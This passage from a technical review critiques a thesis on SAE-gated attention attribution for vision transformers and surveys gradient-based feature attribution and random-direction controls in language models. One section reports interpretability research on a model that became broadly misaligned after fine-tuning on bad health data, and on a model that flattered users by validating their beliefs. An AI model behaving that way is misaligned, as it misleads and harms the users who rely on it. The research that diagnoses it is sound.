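For example, if five patches have scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 13, the median is 3 and the MAD is 1. With κ = 0.5 and c_max = 10, the gates are about 0.26, 0.47, 1, 2.1 and 9.9. In the TransMM example, gates of 2 and 0.5 would change the two patches' values from 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.4 and 0.25, which reverses their order.

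A patch's gate depends on how its score compares with the median, not on whether the score is positive. If every patch in an image counts against the class, the patches that count against it least still get gates above 1. If most patches support the class, an irrelevant patch with a score of zero gets a gate below 1.

Šula chose the median because most features are inactive at any patch, so most scores should be near zero and only unusual patches should receive large corrections. The thesis's SAEs for medical images don't quite fit this reasoning, because they keep the 128 strongest features at every patch. By the definition of the MAD, at least half the patches lie one MAD or more from the median. Šula's settings for chest X-rays (κ = 1, c_max = 50) strengthen or weaken all of those patches by a factor of about ten or more. The factor is at least 2.1 with the settings for ImageNet and at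 least 1.17 with those for endoscopy.

The thesis's formula also differs from that of Chefer and colleagues. It adds the identity matrix to Ā, although the update already keeps the old R, and applies the gates to the sum. Each update therefore multiplies a patch's own row of R by 1 + w_t before adding anything from attention. That factor is 2 for a neutral gate, 51 for a gate of 50 and 1.02 for a gate of 1/50, so the strongest gate enlarges the row about 25 times relative to a neutral gate, while the weakest only halves it. Šula describes the gates as symmetric, but if the code follows the formula, they mainly amplify, and the amplification compounds at every gated layer.

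### Datasets and autoencoders

Šula tested the method on three kinds of image:

- **Chest X-rays.** COVID-QU-Ex contains 33,920 images of patients with COVID-19, patients with other pneumonia, and healthy people. The classifier, a ViT-B/16 trained for this task, is 95.4% accurate.
- **Endoscopy.** The images come from Hyperkvasir and show six anatomical landmarks in the digestive tract. The classifier is another ViT-B/16.
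- **Natural photographs.** Šula used 10,000 ImageNet pictures and a CLIP ViT-B/32. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and this version picks the right ImageNet class 72.7% of the time without training on the classes.

All the SAEs have 49,152 features for activations of 768 dimensions. Šula trained the medical ones on patch activations only and took the ImageNet ones from *Prisma* (2025), an open-source toolkit with more than 80 pre-trained SAEs. Šula aimed for the medical SAEs to explain over 95% of the variance in the activations, but they explain 91–94% in the three layers Šula ended up using for X-rays.

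The evaluation replaces whole patches with the image's mean value. Faithfulness Correlation uses subsets of 20 patches. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, 20 patches are about 10% of the total for a ViT-B/16 but about 40% for a ViT-B/32, so the ImageNet scores aren't comparable with the medical ones.

### Test results

The table shows Šula's results on test images not used to choose the settings. The shuffled rows show results from the same method with the dictionary's columns randomly reordered.

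| Dataset | Method | SaCo (higher is better) | Faithfulness Correlation (higher is better) | Pixel Flipping (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | TransMM | 0.459 | 0.309 | 93.17 |
| Chest X-rays | Real features | 0.507 | 0.442 | 83.06 |
| Chest X-rays | Shuffled | 0.434 | 0.319 | 96.66 |
| Endoscopy | TransMM | 0.504 | 0.479 | 94.50 |
| Endoscopy | Real features | 0.656 | 0.525 | 92.82 |
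| Endoscopy | Shuffled | 0.567 | 0.480 | 95.44 |
| ImageNet | TransMM | 0.250 | 0.314 | 8.83 |
| ImageNet | Real features | 0.337 | 0.358 | 8.52 |
| ImageNet | Shuffled | 0.242 | 0.250 | 9.70 |

The real features did best in all nine comparisons. Eight of their nine improvements over TransMM are statistically significant. The exception is Pixel Flipping on endoscopy, where the difference of 1.68 is smaller than the uncertainty of about 2.4 in each score.

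The size of the gain varies by metric and dataset. On X-rays, Faithfulness Correlation rose by 43% and SaCo by only 10.5%. On endoscopy images, Faithfulness Correlation rose by 9.7% and SaCo by 30.3%. Pixel Flipping improved by 10.8% on X-rays but by less than 4% on the other two datasets. Šula suggests that TransMM already finds the most important patches, which largely determine the Pixel Flipping score, so the gates mainly correct the attributions of moderately important patches.

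The endoscopy scores are higher on the project page, *Feature-Gradient Attribution*, than in the thesis, with a SaCo of 0.727 rather than 0.656, a Faithfulness Correlation of 0.550 rather than 0.525, and a Pixel Flipping score of 93.31 rather than 92.82. The scores for plain TransMM are the same in both versions, as are all the X-ray and ImageNet results that appear in both. A different gate setting could explain the difference. On validation images, raising c_max to 50 at the thesis's value of κ gave a SaCo gain of 49.2%, close to the project page's 44.3%.

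Šula reports that real features score higher on SaCo than shuffled ones, by 7.3% for X-rays, 8.9% for endoscopy and 39.3% for ImageNet. These percentages aren't comparable, because the first two are differences in SaCo multiplied by 100 and the third is a relative increase. The relative increases are 17%, 16% and 39%. The absolute differences are 0.073, 0.089 and 0.095, so the advantage on ImageNet is much less exceptional than it looks.

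### The effect of stronger gates

Šula tuned the method separately for each dataset by first gating one layer at a time, from layer 2 to layer 10, then trying three to five combinations of layers, and finally trying nine pairs of values for κ and c_max on the best combination. The table shows the validation gains over TransMM from the second step, with κ = 0.5 and c_max = 10.

| Dataset | Layers | SaCo | Faithfulness Correlation | Pixel Flipping |
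|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Best single layer | 4.1% | 16.5% | 3.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 2, 3 and 4 | 10.0% | 32.3% | 7.9% |
| Endoscopy | Best single layer | 16.5% | 8.4% | 2.3% |
| Endoscopy | 4, 6 and 7 | 30.9% | 14.0% | 2.6% |
| ImageNet | Best single layer | 23.6% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| ImageNet | 5, 6 and 10 | 40.0% | 11.7% | 3.9% |

The tuning doesn't seem to have overfitted the validation images. With the final X-ray settings, the gains were 9.5%, 39.4% and 10.9% on the validation images and 10.5%, 43.0% and 10.8% on the test images.

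Šula attributes the advantage of several layers to complementary information, such as textures from one layer and object parts from another. But gating three layers also makes the correction stronger, because three gates of up to 10 can multiply a patch's influence by up to 1,000 along some paths through the network. A single layer with a larger c_max would have been a fairer comparison.

The layers chosen also show no simple pattern in where useful features are. The best combination for X-rays is layers 2, 3 and 4, even though Šula suggests that early layers contribute little because they encode low-level textures. For ImageNet, the thesis uses layers 5, 6 and 10, while *Feature-Gradient Gating* uses 3, 4 and 9.

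Stronger gates can raise SaCo without improving the order of the patches. In the earlier SaCo example, three groups had total scores of 6, 3 and 1, and removing them lowered the class probability by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, which gave a SaCo of 0.6. If we raise the first total from 6 to 60, the three pairs contribute +57, +59 and −2, and SaCo becomes 114/118, or 0.97. The ranking is the same, so the Pixel Flipping score wouldn't change.

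The validation results fit this pattern. On ImageNet, raising c_max from 10 to 50 in the thesis increased the SaCo gain from 40.0% to 51.4% but cut the Faithfulness Correlation gain from 11.7% to 3.5%. In the workshop paper, raising the corresponding setting, the gate base α, from 5 to 20 increased SaCo from 0.384 to 0.426 but worsened Pixel Flipping from 8.14 to 8.52.

Exaggerated scores can't explain the whole improvement. Pixel Flipping depends only on the order of the patches, so its 10.8% improvement on X-rays means the gates improved that order. Shuffled gates with the same settings lowered SaCo on X-rays instead of raising it. Squaring TransMM's scores would make them more extreme without changing their order, so comparing against the squared scores would show how much of the SaCo gain comes from exaggeration alone.

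### Activations or gradients alone

Šula also tested whether the method needs both the feature strengths and the gradient. The activation-only version, which ignores the gradient, generally matched TransMM or did slightly better, with SaCo gains of 2–6% in most layers. Its gates are the same for every class, so these gains can't come from identifying which features support the prediction. They may come from finding patches with a lot of content.

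On Faithfulness Correlation and Pixel Flipping, the gradient-only version did no better than plain TransMM in most layers and often did worse in late layers. But on SaCo, it beat both TransMM and the activation-only version, and on endoscopy it also beat the full method.

This exception weakens Šula's conclusion that neither signal alone matches the combination. The gradient-only score measures the gradient along the same direction for every patch, so it contains no information about which features a patch has. If gates built from that score can raise SaCo on endoscopy more than the full method does, a high SaCo there isn't evidence that the method has identified meaningful features.

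### What shuffling the dictionary removes

The shuffled dictionary is Šula's main evidence that the features' meaning matters. Šula describes shuffling as preserving sparsity, activation statistics and reconstruction quality, and removing only the link between features and concepts.

Shuffling changes the reconstruction, however, because each strength now multiplies another feature's direction. In the earlier three-feature example, the strengths are (0, 0, 5) and the third direction is (0.6, 0.8), so the reconstruction is (3, 4), and the gradient (1, 2) gives a score of 11. If shuffling moves (1, 0) into third place, the same strengths give a reconstruction of (5, 0) and a score of 5. If it moves (0, 1) there, the reconstruction is (0, 5) and the score is 10.

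With real features, the score approximates gradient times activation. After shuffling, the score is the dot product of the gradient and a vector the network never produced. So shuffling should hurt the method as long as the learned features reconstruct the activation, even if people can't interpret them.

A dictionary of random directions with a matching encoder might also do well on this test. As calculated earlier, such a dictionary can give a score close to a constant times gradient times activation, and the normalization step removes any positive constant factor. Its gates would then be almost the same as those from gradient times activation.

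The shuffled score isn't pure noise either. Averaged over all possible shuffles, it equals

(Σ_k f_k) × (g·Σ_k d_k) / K,

which is the activation-only score times the gradient-only score, divided by the number of features. In the example, this is 5 × 5.2 / 3, or about 8.7, which is also the average of 5, 10 and 11. Any single shuffle can be far from this average. But both of the scores in the formula sometimes beat TransMM on their own, which may help explain why shuffled features raised SaCo on endoscopy from 0.504 to 0.567. Šula attributes such gains to sparsity, which might reduce noise regardless of meaning. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

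The comparison also favours the real features because Šula chose the layers and gate settings that worked best with them, then used the same ones for the shuffled dictionary. On X-rays, these were the strongest gates in the search, which do the most damage when the scores are wrong. With weaker gates, the shuffled version would have stayed closer to TransMM.

### The Direct baseline

*Feature-Gradient Gating* describes a stricter comparison, called Direct, which computes the gates from the activation and gradient (g·x) without the SAE and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. This makes it the natural test of whether the projection contributes anything. The paper's supplement explains how Direct's score differs from the SAE-based score but gives no results for Direct, and the thesis doesn't include this baseline.

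There are good reasons to expect Direct to improve on TransMM. TransMM uses only how much information attention moves between positions, while gradient times activation also uses what each vector contains, including everything the MLP layers have added to it. Šula mentions another method, TokenTM, that improves TransMM by adding information about the MLP layers, apparently without a learned dictionary.

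The feature score and the Direct score should often be similar, because the paper's SAEs reconstruct most of the activation, explaining 95–96% of its variance in the X-ray layers and about 98% in the ImageNet layers. But even a small reconstruction error can change the score a lot, so if the real features beat Direct, discarding that error would be a plausible cause. The LayerNorm step in the SAEs would be another plausible cause, unless Direct included the same step.

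Sparsity is also a doubtful explanation for the gains, because the paper's X-ray SAEs have enough active features, on average, to span the whole activation space.

The thesis and the paper both gate layers 2, 3 and 4 for X-rays, even though the thesis's SAEs use only 128 features per patch. Faithfulness Correlation was 0.442 on the thesis's test images and 0.414 on the paper's validation images. SaCo was 0.507 for the thesis and 0.400 for the paper. The images and gate settings differ, so these scores don't show whether sparser features work better.

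### Which features changed the maps

Even if Direct produced equally good heatmaps, an SAE could still help explain why the method strengthened or weakened a particular patch. Šula examined this in the 100 ImageNet images whose maps improved most across the three measures. For each image, Šula found the patches whose attribution changed most and the feature that contributed most to the change, then looked at the ten validation images that activated that feature most strongly to work out what it detects.

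Some of the results look sensible. A layer-6 feature, which responds to faces, weakened patches showing people in pictures labelled "academic gown" or "cloak". Another, which responds to watermarks and other text, weakened patches containing copyright labels. A third, which responds to fur, strengthened patches in pictures of schipperkes and border collies but weakened them in pictures of Pekinese. Šula suggests that fur doesn't help the network distinguish the Pekinese from similar breeds.

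The same features also caused failures. In pictures of giant pandas, the fur feature weakened attribution on the animal's own fur, and the map became less faithful. A feature for feathers and animal skin weakened attribution in 96% of cases. In pictures of vultures and bald eagles, it removed attribution from the bird itself. This feature was the most frequent cause of worse maps among the layer-6 features.

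These examples are weaker evidence than the test results because Šula selected the successes from the most improved images. Each score is also a sum of contributions from many features. The face feature, number 10968 in layer 6, also appears in the paper, which reports an average of 1,718 active features per patch in that layer. Even the largest contribution could be a small part of the sum, so removing one feature might barely change the gate.

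The features' names are uncertain too. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, point out that attention mixes information across the image, so the patch where a feature is active may not be what activates it. They traced CLIP features back to the patches that caused them to activate, which were often in a different part of the image from where the features were active. One feature seemed to respond to an open mouth but also needed eyes and a nose, so they interpreted it as a "roaring face" feature. Inserting the patches they identified restored a feature's activation better than inserting the patches where it was most active.

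The workshop paper also includes a layer-7 feature that responds to edges and changes of colour but has no clear meaning to a human. It still affects the gates, and the paper cites it as evidence that the method works beyond human concepts. This seems to conflict with the thesis's conclusion that the features must correspond to visual concepts. Šula's case studies cover only ImageNet, so they don't show whether the X-ray features, which gave the largest gain in Faithfulness Correlation, correspond to anything a radiologist would recognize.

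## Does it improve attributions in language models?

In language models, multiplying a feature's strength by the gradient along its direction gives a good estimate of what removing that feature will do. It also identifies important features better than strength alone. But neither result shows that features make gradients more reliable, because most of the experiments use SAE features throughout and vary only whether the ranking includes a gradient.

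### Attribution patching for single features

Attribution patching works for single features in the same way as for whole activations. Marks and colleagues give the example of a pair of prompts, "The teacher" and "The teachers", with a score m equal to the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". For a feature with strength f_k on the first prompt and f_k,patch on the second, the estimate is

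estimated change in m = (g·d_k) × (f_k,patch − f_k).

Suppose a feature for singular nouns has strength 5 on "teacher" and 1 on "teachers", and the gradient along its direction is −0.4. The estimated change is −0.4 × (1 − 5), or 1.6, in favour of "are". With only one prompt, f_k,patch is zero, and the estimate is the weighted reading with its sign reversed.

The reconstruction error, which Šula's patch scores discard, gets its own score in the same way, g·(e_patch − e).

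Marks and colleagues also use a version based on Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient at ten points between the two values. It takes more computation, partly because it has to process one layer at a time. On 30 prompts, the plain estimates were mostly accurate for both features and errors, but too small in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. The averaged version was much more accurate there, so they used it for their main experiments.

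The estimates were also accurate in other tests. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.987 between the sizes of the gradient estimates and the sizes of the measured effects across 303 removals of single features in Pythia-410M. But the estimates correlated less strongly (0.506) with the share of the change in the model's probabilities that fell on the chosen token. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a feature affects only the output of interest.

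### Gradients help to choose features

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, tested GradSAE, which ranks features by their weighted reading, averaged over the tokens of the prompt. The baseline ranks features by average strength alone. They used Gemma 2 9B Instruct, with an SAE at layer 9, on reading-comprehension questions that the model had answered correctly. They switched off the top-ranked features and counted how many answers were still exactly right.

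| Features switched off | Still correct, ranked by strength | Still correct, ranked by GradSAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| Half the number active at the last token | 53.4% | 30.6% |

The gradient clearly helps to find important features, but not to find unimportant ones, since switching off the lowest-ranked features left at least 98% of answers correct with either method. Shu and colleagues also tried to make the model answer a different question about the same passage by replacing the top features with those from that question. This worked in at most 8.0% of cases with GradSAE and 4.6% with the baseline, so the chosen features were much more useful for disrupting an answer than for producing another one.

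Guo and colleagues give an example in which a ranking made without gradients fails badly. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature ranked first by statistical association with the output barely changed this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The gradient came close to predicting both results. They picked this example after seeing the data, but across four pairs of models and SAEs, features chosen by gradient also had larger average effects on new prompts than features chosen by correlation, rank tests or linear probes.

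However, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, learned a ranking that did significantly better than every gradient method they tested on a benchmark of attention heads, MLP blocks and the connections between them. They trained a mask that keeps the top k components of the model and replaces the rest, with k changing at every step. They prove that the first training step uses a version of gradient times input, and that a single step gives, on average, a version of Integrated Gradients. Training for longer improves on both.

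### OpenAI's comparison

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used gradients to look for the features behind bad behaviour. They started with an OpenAI model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. From prompts that sometimes led to bad answers and sometimes to good ones, they collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions. For each completion, they scored every feature at every token of the prompt by

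δ_k = −(g·d_k) × ((x − x̄)·d_k),

where g is the gradient of the loss on that completion and x̄ is the average activation over many prompts. They subtracted the aligned completion's scores from the misaligned one's, averaged the differences, and kept the 100 features with the largest results.

For comparison, they took the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned model. They steered with each feature, suppressing it in the misaligned model or adding it to the aligned one, and had GPT-5 grade the answers. More of the features chosen by attribution changed the model's behaviour, and the average change was larger. The same happened in a second experiment, which used 148 pairs of completions from a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't. The same feature, linked to provocative and extreme language, ranked first in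 both experiments. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% in the first and undesirable validation by 40% in the second.

One list compares completions from a single model and the other compares two models, so the lists differ in more than their use of gradients. Comparing the completions by activations alone wouldn't have worked, because the scores use only the prompt's tokens, and a language model's activations on those tokens are the same whatever completion follows. The difference in scores between a good and a bad completion therefore comes entirely from the gradient.

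Steering also isn't an ideal test of attribution. Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that the gradient alone is better for finding features that could steer a model, while attribution finds features that were both influential and active. They don't report results for features ranked by gradient alone, so we can't tell whether including the activation helped.

The formula also leaves out the SAE's encoder, so it measures how far the activation points along each direction even when the SAE would give that feature a strength of zero. For the earlier activation (3, 4) and gradient (1, 2), with x̄ = 0, the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) get scores of size 3, 8 and 11. With the SAE's feature strengths, they would be 0, 0 and 11. The experiment is therefore evidence for using the learned directions, but not for using the SAE's sparse description of each activation.

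Dupre la Tour and Mossing give one reason why features might reduce noise. A feature is the same across tokens and prompts, so its attributions can be averaged, whereas a pixel position shows something different in every image. If the errors in 35 pairs were independent, averaging would cut their standard deviation by a factor of about 6. But neurons and random directions also stay the same across prompts, so averaging doesn't require learned features. Averaging also improves the score for a general behaviour without better explaining any single answer.

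Gradients can also improve the features themselves. Olmo and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 by adding one SAE feature direction at a time to an activation. On average, directions from their gradient SAE raised the probability of the tokens associated with the feature more than five times as much as directions from a similar SAE trained without gradients.

All these comparisons keep the features and add a gradient. To find out whether features improve a gradient-based attribution, we need to keep the gradient and replace the features, for example with neurons.

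### Feature circuits and neuron circuits

Marks and colleagues made that comparison when they searched for circuits, the parts of a model responsible for a particular behaviour. Their circuits contain every feature and error term whose average estimated effect exceeds a threshold. To test a circuit C, they replace everything outside it with its average value and measure how much of the model's performance survives:

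faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the empty circuit. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. They repeated the search with individual neurons, by which they mean single entries of the model's internal vectors.

On four tasks that required matching a verb to its subject, a circuit of about 100 features and error terms accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. In Gemma-2-2B, the numbers were about 500 and 50,000. These results leave out the first third of each circuit, because early layers respond to specific words, which differed between the training and test prompts.

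Part of the gap comes from counting each error term as a single component, even though it is a whole vector containing everything the SAE failed to rebuild at one position. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, so they also tested the circuits without error terms. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely damaged the model, while removing those in the attention and MLP outputs did less harm. The features alone therefore miss information that the model needs. Researchers also disagree about whether circuits made of neurons are sparse, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that they are.

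A smaller circuit isn't evidence of more accurate scores either. In the three-direction example, the feature (0.6, 0.8) accounts for the whole score of 11, while the two neurons account for 3 and 8. If the model is linear, both descriptions predict the effect of every removal exactly, even though the feature description is shorter.

Shorter descriptions can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses', using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They found the 67 features the classifier used, judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, and switched those off. The table shows the results on balanced data, along with those of three automatic alternatives. The methods in the last two rows used the balanced data to pick the features or neurons most responsible for the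 gender signal.

| Components removed | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| 55 random SAE features | 61.8% | 87.5% |
| 55 features judged irrelevant by people | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| 55 features chosen automatically | 88.5% | 54.3% |
| 55 neurons chosen automatically | 75.5% | 73.2% |

Features were better than neurons for separating gender from profession, even when people didn't choose the features. According to Marks and colleagues, the neurons that carried most of the gender signal were also useful for predicting the profession. This is good evidence that features are better units to intervene on, but it doesn't show whether the gradient estimates were more accurate for features than for neurons.

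### Connections between features

A circuit also has edges, which describe how features in one layer affect features in later layers. Marks and colleagues estimate these effects with gradients too, but their faithfulness test removes only features, so it doesn't check the edge estimates.

David, writing on LessWrong, reports a negative result from a replication in GPT-2 small. He looked for the feature that contributed most to the model's prediction on each of five prompts. This feature promoted the model's most likely token in only two of them: the closing parenthesis after "Copyright (C" and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". The strongest edges leading into those two features didn't explain them. Most came from features with no clear meaning, and the rest from one that seemed to promote casual exclamations. He concludes that local approximations can't be chained into a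 full explanation, and that methods covering several layers at once are probably necessary.

Five prompts are too few to show how often the method fails, and David judged the features by reading them. An edge can be accurate even if nobody can interpret it, and the post doesn't compare the estimated edges with measured effects. There is still reason to expect edges to be less reliable than single features, because an edge's score multiplies the derivative of the output with respect to one feature by the derivative of that feature with respect to an earlier one. If each derivative is 20% too small, their product is 36% too small.

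### Stability with and without an SAE

In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether an SAE makes attributions more stable. They turned patients' medical records into text and fine-tuned a language model, ModernBERT, to distinguish people with mild cognitive impairment from healthy controls. They applied six attribution methods to the model's last layer, with and without an SAE, and measured relative input and output stability (RIS and ROS). The table shows RIS; lower values mean more stable attributions.

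| Method | Impaired, without / with SAE | Controls, without / with SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Activation alone | 14.30 / 21.31 | 14.24 / 19.33 |
| Feature ablation | 23.15 / 23.56 | 22.56 / 23.62 |
| Layer conductance | 12.40 / 5.63 | 5.65 / 5.61 |
| Gradient SHAP | 5.62 / 5.62 | 5.63 / 5.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5.62 / 5.62 | 5.63 / 5.62 |
| Gradient times activation | 5.61 / 5.63 | 5.62 / 5.62 |

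The SAE had almost no effect on the stability of gradient times activation, Integrated Gradients or Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients between the input and a set of baselines. The SAE made activations less stable and feature ablation slightly less so. Only layer conductance, a relative of Integrated Gradients for hidden layers, became much more stable, and only in the impaired group. ROS showed the same pattern. In a second task with three groups of patients, layer conductance again became much more stable in one group, but feature ablation became slightly more stable.

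The paper describes these results inconsistently. One passage says that the gradient methods hardly changed, which matches the table. Another reports highly significant stability gains for Gradient SHAP and Integrated Gradients. But the figures given for that test, such as a fall from 0.433 to 0.134 for Gradient SHAP in the control group, are the same as the paper's sparseness scores, so they show that the maps became less sparse rather than more stable.

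The measure may also be the problem. The three gradient methods all have a ROS of about 16.93, with or without an SAE, even though their sparseness scores differ a lot. This suggests that something other than the maps, perhaps a constant in the formula, determines most of the result.

Mamalakis and colleagues got the largest improvement from a separate network they trained to combine the six attributions. With the SAE, the network's RIS fell from 5.05 to 1.62 in the impaired group and from 5.07 to 1.00 in the controls. But its training loss includes RIS and ROS, so these scores aren't independent evidence. Mamalakis and colleagues also didn't test faithfulness. The SAE was trained on only 200,000 tokens, about eight per feature, so a better-trained one might give different results.

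### Gradients of a probe

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, got much weaker results than Guo and colleagues, probably because they took gradients from a different model than the one they tested. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from GPT-2 Small's SAE features whether a film review was positive. They attributed the probe's output to the features with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. Then they changed those features inside GPT-2 and measured how much its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

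For a probe with one hidden layer, the correlation between the sizes of the scores and the sizes of the effects across 116 features was 0.28 for SHAP and Integrated Gradients and 0.20 for gradient times input. The 0.20 correlation wasn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. None of the methods reliably predicted the direction of the effect. Yet their rankings of the features had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, so agreement between attribution methods is not evidence that they are right.

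In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. They either added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. They then checked whether the attributions picked out the features whose strengths had changed, and whether the attributions matched the effects of removing features from GPT-2. They measured the first with AUROC, the probability that a changed feature gets a higher score than an unchanged one. The results are for SHAP scores computed separately for each sentence.

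| Edit | AUROC for changed features (0.5 is chance) | Correlation with removal effects |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment added | 0.792 | 0.536 |
| Sentiment deleted | 0.520 | 0.254 |

After a deletion, SHAP was hardly better than chance at finding the changed features, though its scores still correlated weakly with the measured effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that SHAP does poorly here because deleting a word spreads small changes over many features. A simpler reason may be that the scores come from the edited sentence, as they do in the second test. The deleted word's features may no longer be active there, and inactive features usually get scores near zero.

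GPT-2 may use its features differently from a probe trained on them, so even a perfect explanation of the probe could be a poor explanation of GPT-2. These weak correlations therefore provide little evidence about how accurate GPT-2's own gradients are.

### Smaller edits are easier to predict

Removing a feature changes the activation by Δ = −f_k d_k. The true effect is

F(x + Δ) − F(x) = g·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ + …,

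where g·Δ is the gradient's estimate and H is the matrix of second derivatives. If we make the edit ten times smaller, the first term becomes ten times smaller and the second a hundred times smaller, so the estimate's relative error falls by about a factor of ten.

A gradient usually predicts the effect of a small change more accurately than that of a large one. If the output is x² and x = 10, the gradient is 20. Setting x to zero lowers the output by 100, but the gradient predicts a fall of 200. Lowering x by 1 lowers the output by 19, and the gradient predicts 20. Removing one of many active features is usually a much smaller change than setting the whole activation to zero, so the gradient should predict its effect better, even if the feature has no meaning.

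Olmo and colleagues found that raw gradients can work well without a dictionary. They added random perturbations to GPT-2's activations and measured the change in the loss. The size of a perturbation was a poor predictor of its effect, which could vary by a factor of up to a thousand depending on direction. The gradient was generally a better predictor, especially for small perturbations and in later layers.

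They also found that, from layer 3 onwards, the gradient was larger along the differences between real activations than along random directions. Directions learned from activations may therefore capture more of the gradient than random ones, but a larger derivative isn't necessarily a more accurate estimate of an edit's effect. To test whether learned features make the estimates more accurate, researchers would need to compare predicted and measured effects for edits of the same length along features, neurons and random directions.

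## Do random directions do as well as learned ones?

SAEs with random directions score almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests but much worse on others, and the result depends on which part of the SAE is random. Most of this evidence is only indirectly relevant to attribution, because the experiments measure how well an SAE reconstructs, labels or edits activations and don't use gradients.

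Two experiments described earlier come closer to testing this, but both have weak controls. Šula's shuffled dictionary also ruins the reconstruction. The 55 random features that Marks and colleagues removed were probably mostly inactive, since an SAE uses few of its features on any given input, and removing an inactive feature does nothing. A fair comparison would use random features about as active as the selected ones.

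### What each control removes

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain activity that seemed to predict emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran.

The paper produces a similar result with BERT, a language model, using random weights. A simple classifier trained on the random model's activations could predict, with some accuracy, whether sentences from film reviews were positive. Random weights still pass on information about which words a sentence contains, so better-than-chance accuracy doesn't show that a network has learned anything. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomized system and choosing the kind of randomization to suit the question.

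| Control | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random directions | The size of each edit | Any connection with the model's activations |
| Covariance-matched random directions | The size of each edit, and the directions in which activations vary most | Finer structure, such as clusters or separate concepts |
| Other directions from the same dictionary | The size of each edit, and whatever SAE training gives to all directions | The choice of a particular feature |
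| Permuted features | The set of directions, and the number and size of the active strengths | The match between strengths and directions, and therefore the reconstruction |
| SAE with a frozen random decoder | A trained encoder, and the number of active features | Learned directions |
| SAE with a frozen random encoder | A trained decoder and trained activation thresholds | Learned selection of the inputs that activate each feature |
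| Random dictionary of equal width and sparsity | The number of features, and how many are active | Everything the dictionary learned |
| SAE trained on a randomized network | The text, the network's design and the SAE's training | What the network learned |

Learned directions could beat isotropic ones because of any property that isotropic directions lack. For example, they might do better just because they point where activations vary. Covariance-matched directions also point there, so beating them too would rule out that explanation.

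### Why isotropic noise is a weak control

Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changes the model's predictions. We can judge whether the change is large by comparing it with a control, in which we replace the activation with a random point at the same distance from it. In GPT-2 small, reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities much more than isotropic random points did, which gave SAE errors a reputation for being pathological. Daniel (2024) repeated the comparison on about 2 million tokens and got the same result, but found that the choice of control explained much of the gap.

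Activations vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose a model's activations have 768 dimensions but vary in only 192 of them, and the later layers respond only to those 192. An isotropic random error has, on average, a quarter of its squared length in those 192 dimensions, while an error confined to them has all of it there. For small errors, the change in the predicted probabilities (measured by KL divergence) is roughly proportional to the squared length within those dimensions, so the isotropic error would have about a quarter of the effect of a confined error of the same length.

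Daniel instead draws two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations and uses the difference between them as the direction. An earlier covariance-matched control used the difference between one such vector, r, and the original activation, x. Moving a fraction t of the way from x to r gives (1 − t)x + tr, which removes part of the original activation as well as adding part of r. Daniel found that steps toward r changed the output more than steps along the difference between two random vectors, so the earlier control was too strong for a fair comparison.

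With the new control, SAE errors looked ordinary. In layer 6, reconstructions changed the predictions by nearly the same amount as covariance-matched errors of the same length, across SAE sparsity levels. In other layers, the reconstructions sometimes had more effect than the matched errors and sometimes less.

Even if an SAE's errors are no more harmful than other errors of the same size, they count against the idea that SAEs remove noise. If an SAE discarded mainly what the model ignores, its errors would change the predictions much less than covariance-matched errors of the same length. In GPT-2 small, they generally didn't, so what the SAE discards seems to matter about as much as other variation of the same size. Šula's patch scores leave out the part of the activation that the SAE discards.

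Daniel also moved activations along the directions of single SAE features that were inactive in the passage. These directions had a larger effect than isotropic ones for all three types of SAE tested. Their effect was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than that of covariance-matched directions, depending on the type of SAE and how many features it keeps active. Directions from sparser SAEs had larger effects, but Daniel points out that they may just be closer to the directions in which activations vary most.

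Learned features could likewise have larger derivatives than isotropic random directions merely because they lie along directions in which activations vary. This explanation would fit Olmo and colleagues' results in GPT-2.

Some of the SAEs were trained to preserve the model's output instead of just the activation, so their features should have been the most influential. Daniel was surprised that, at similar sparsity, one type of these SAEs had the weakest feature directions of all. Either its features are worse, or the size of the model's response is a poor measure of a feature's quality.

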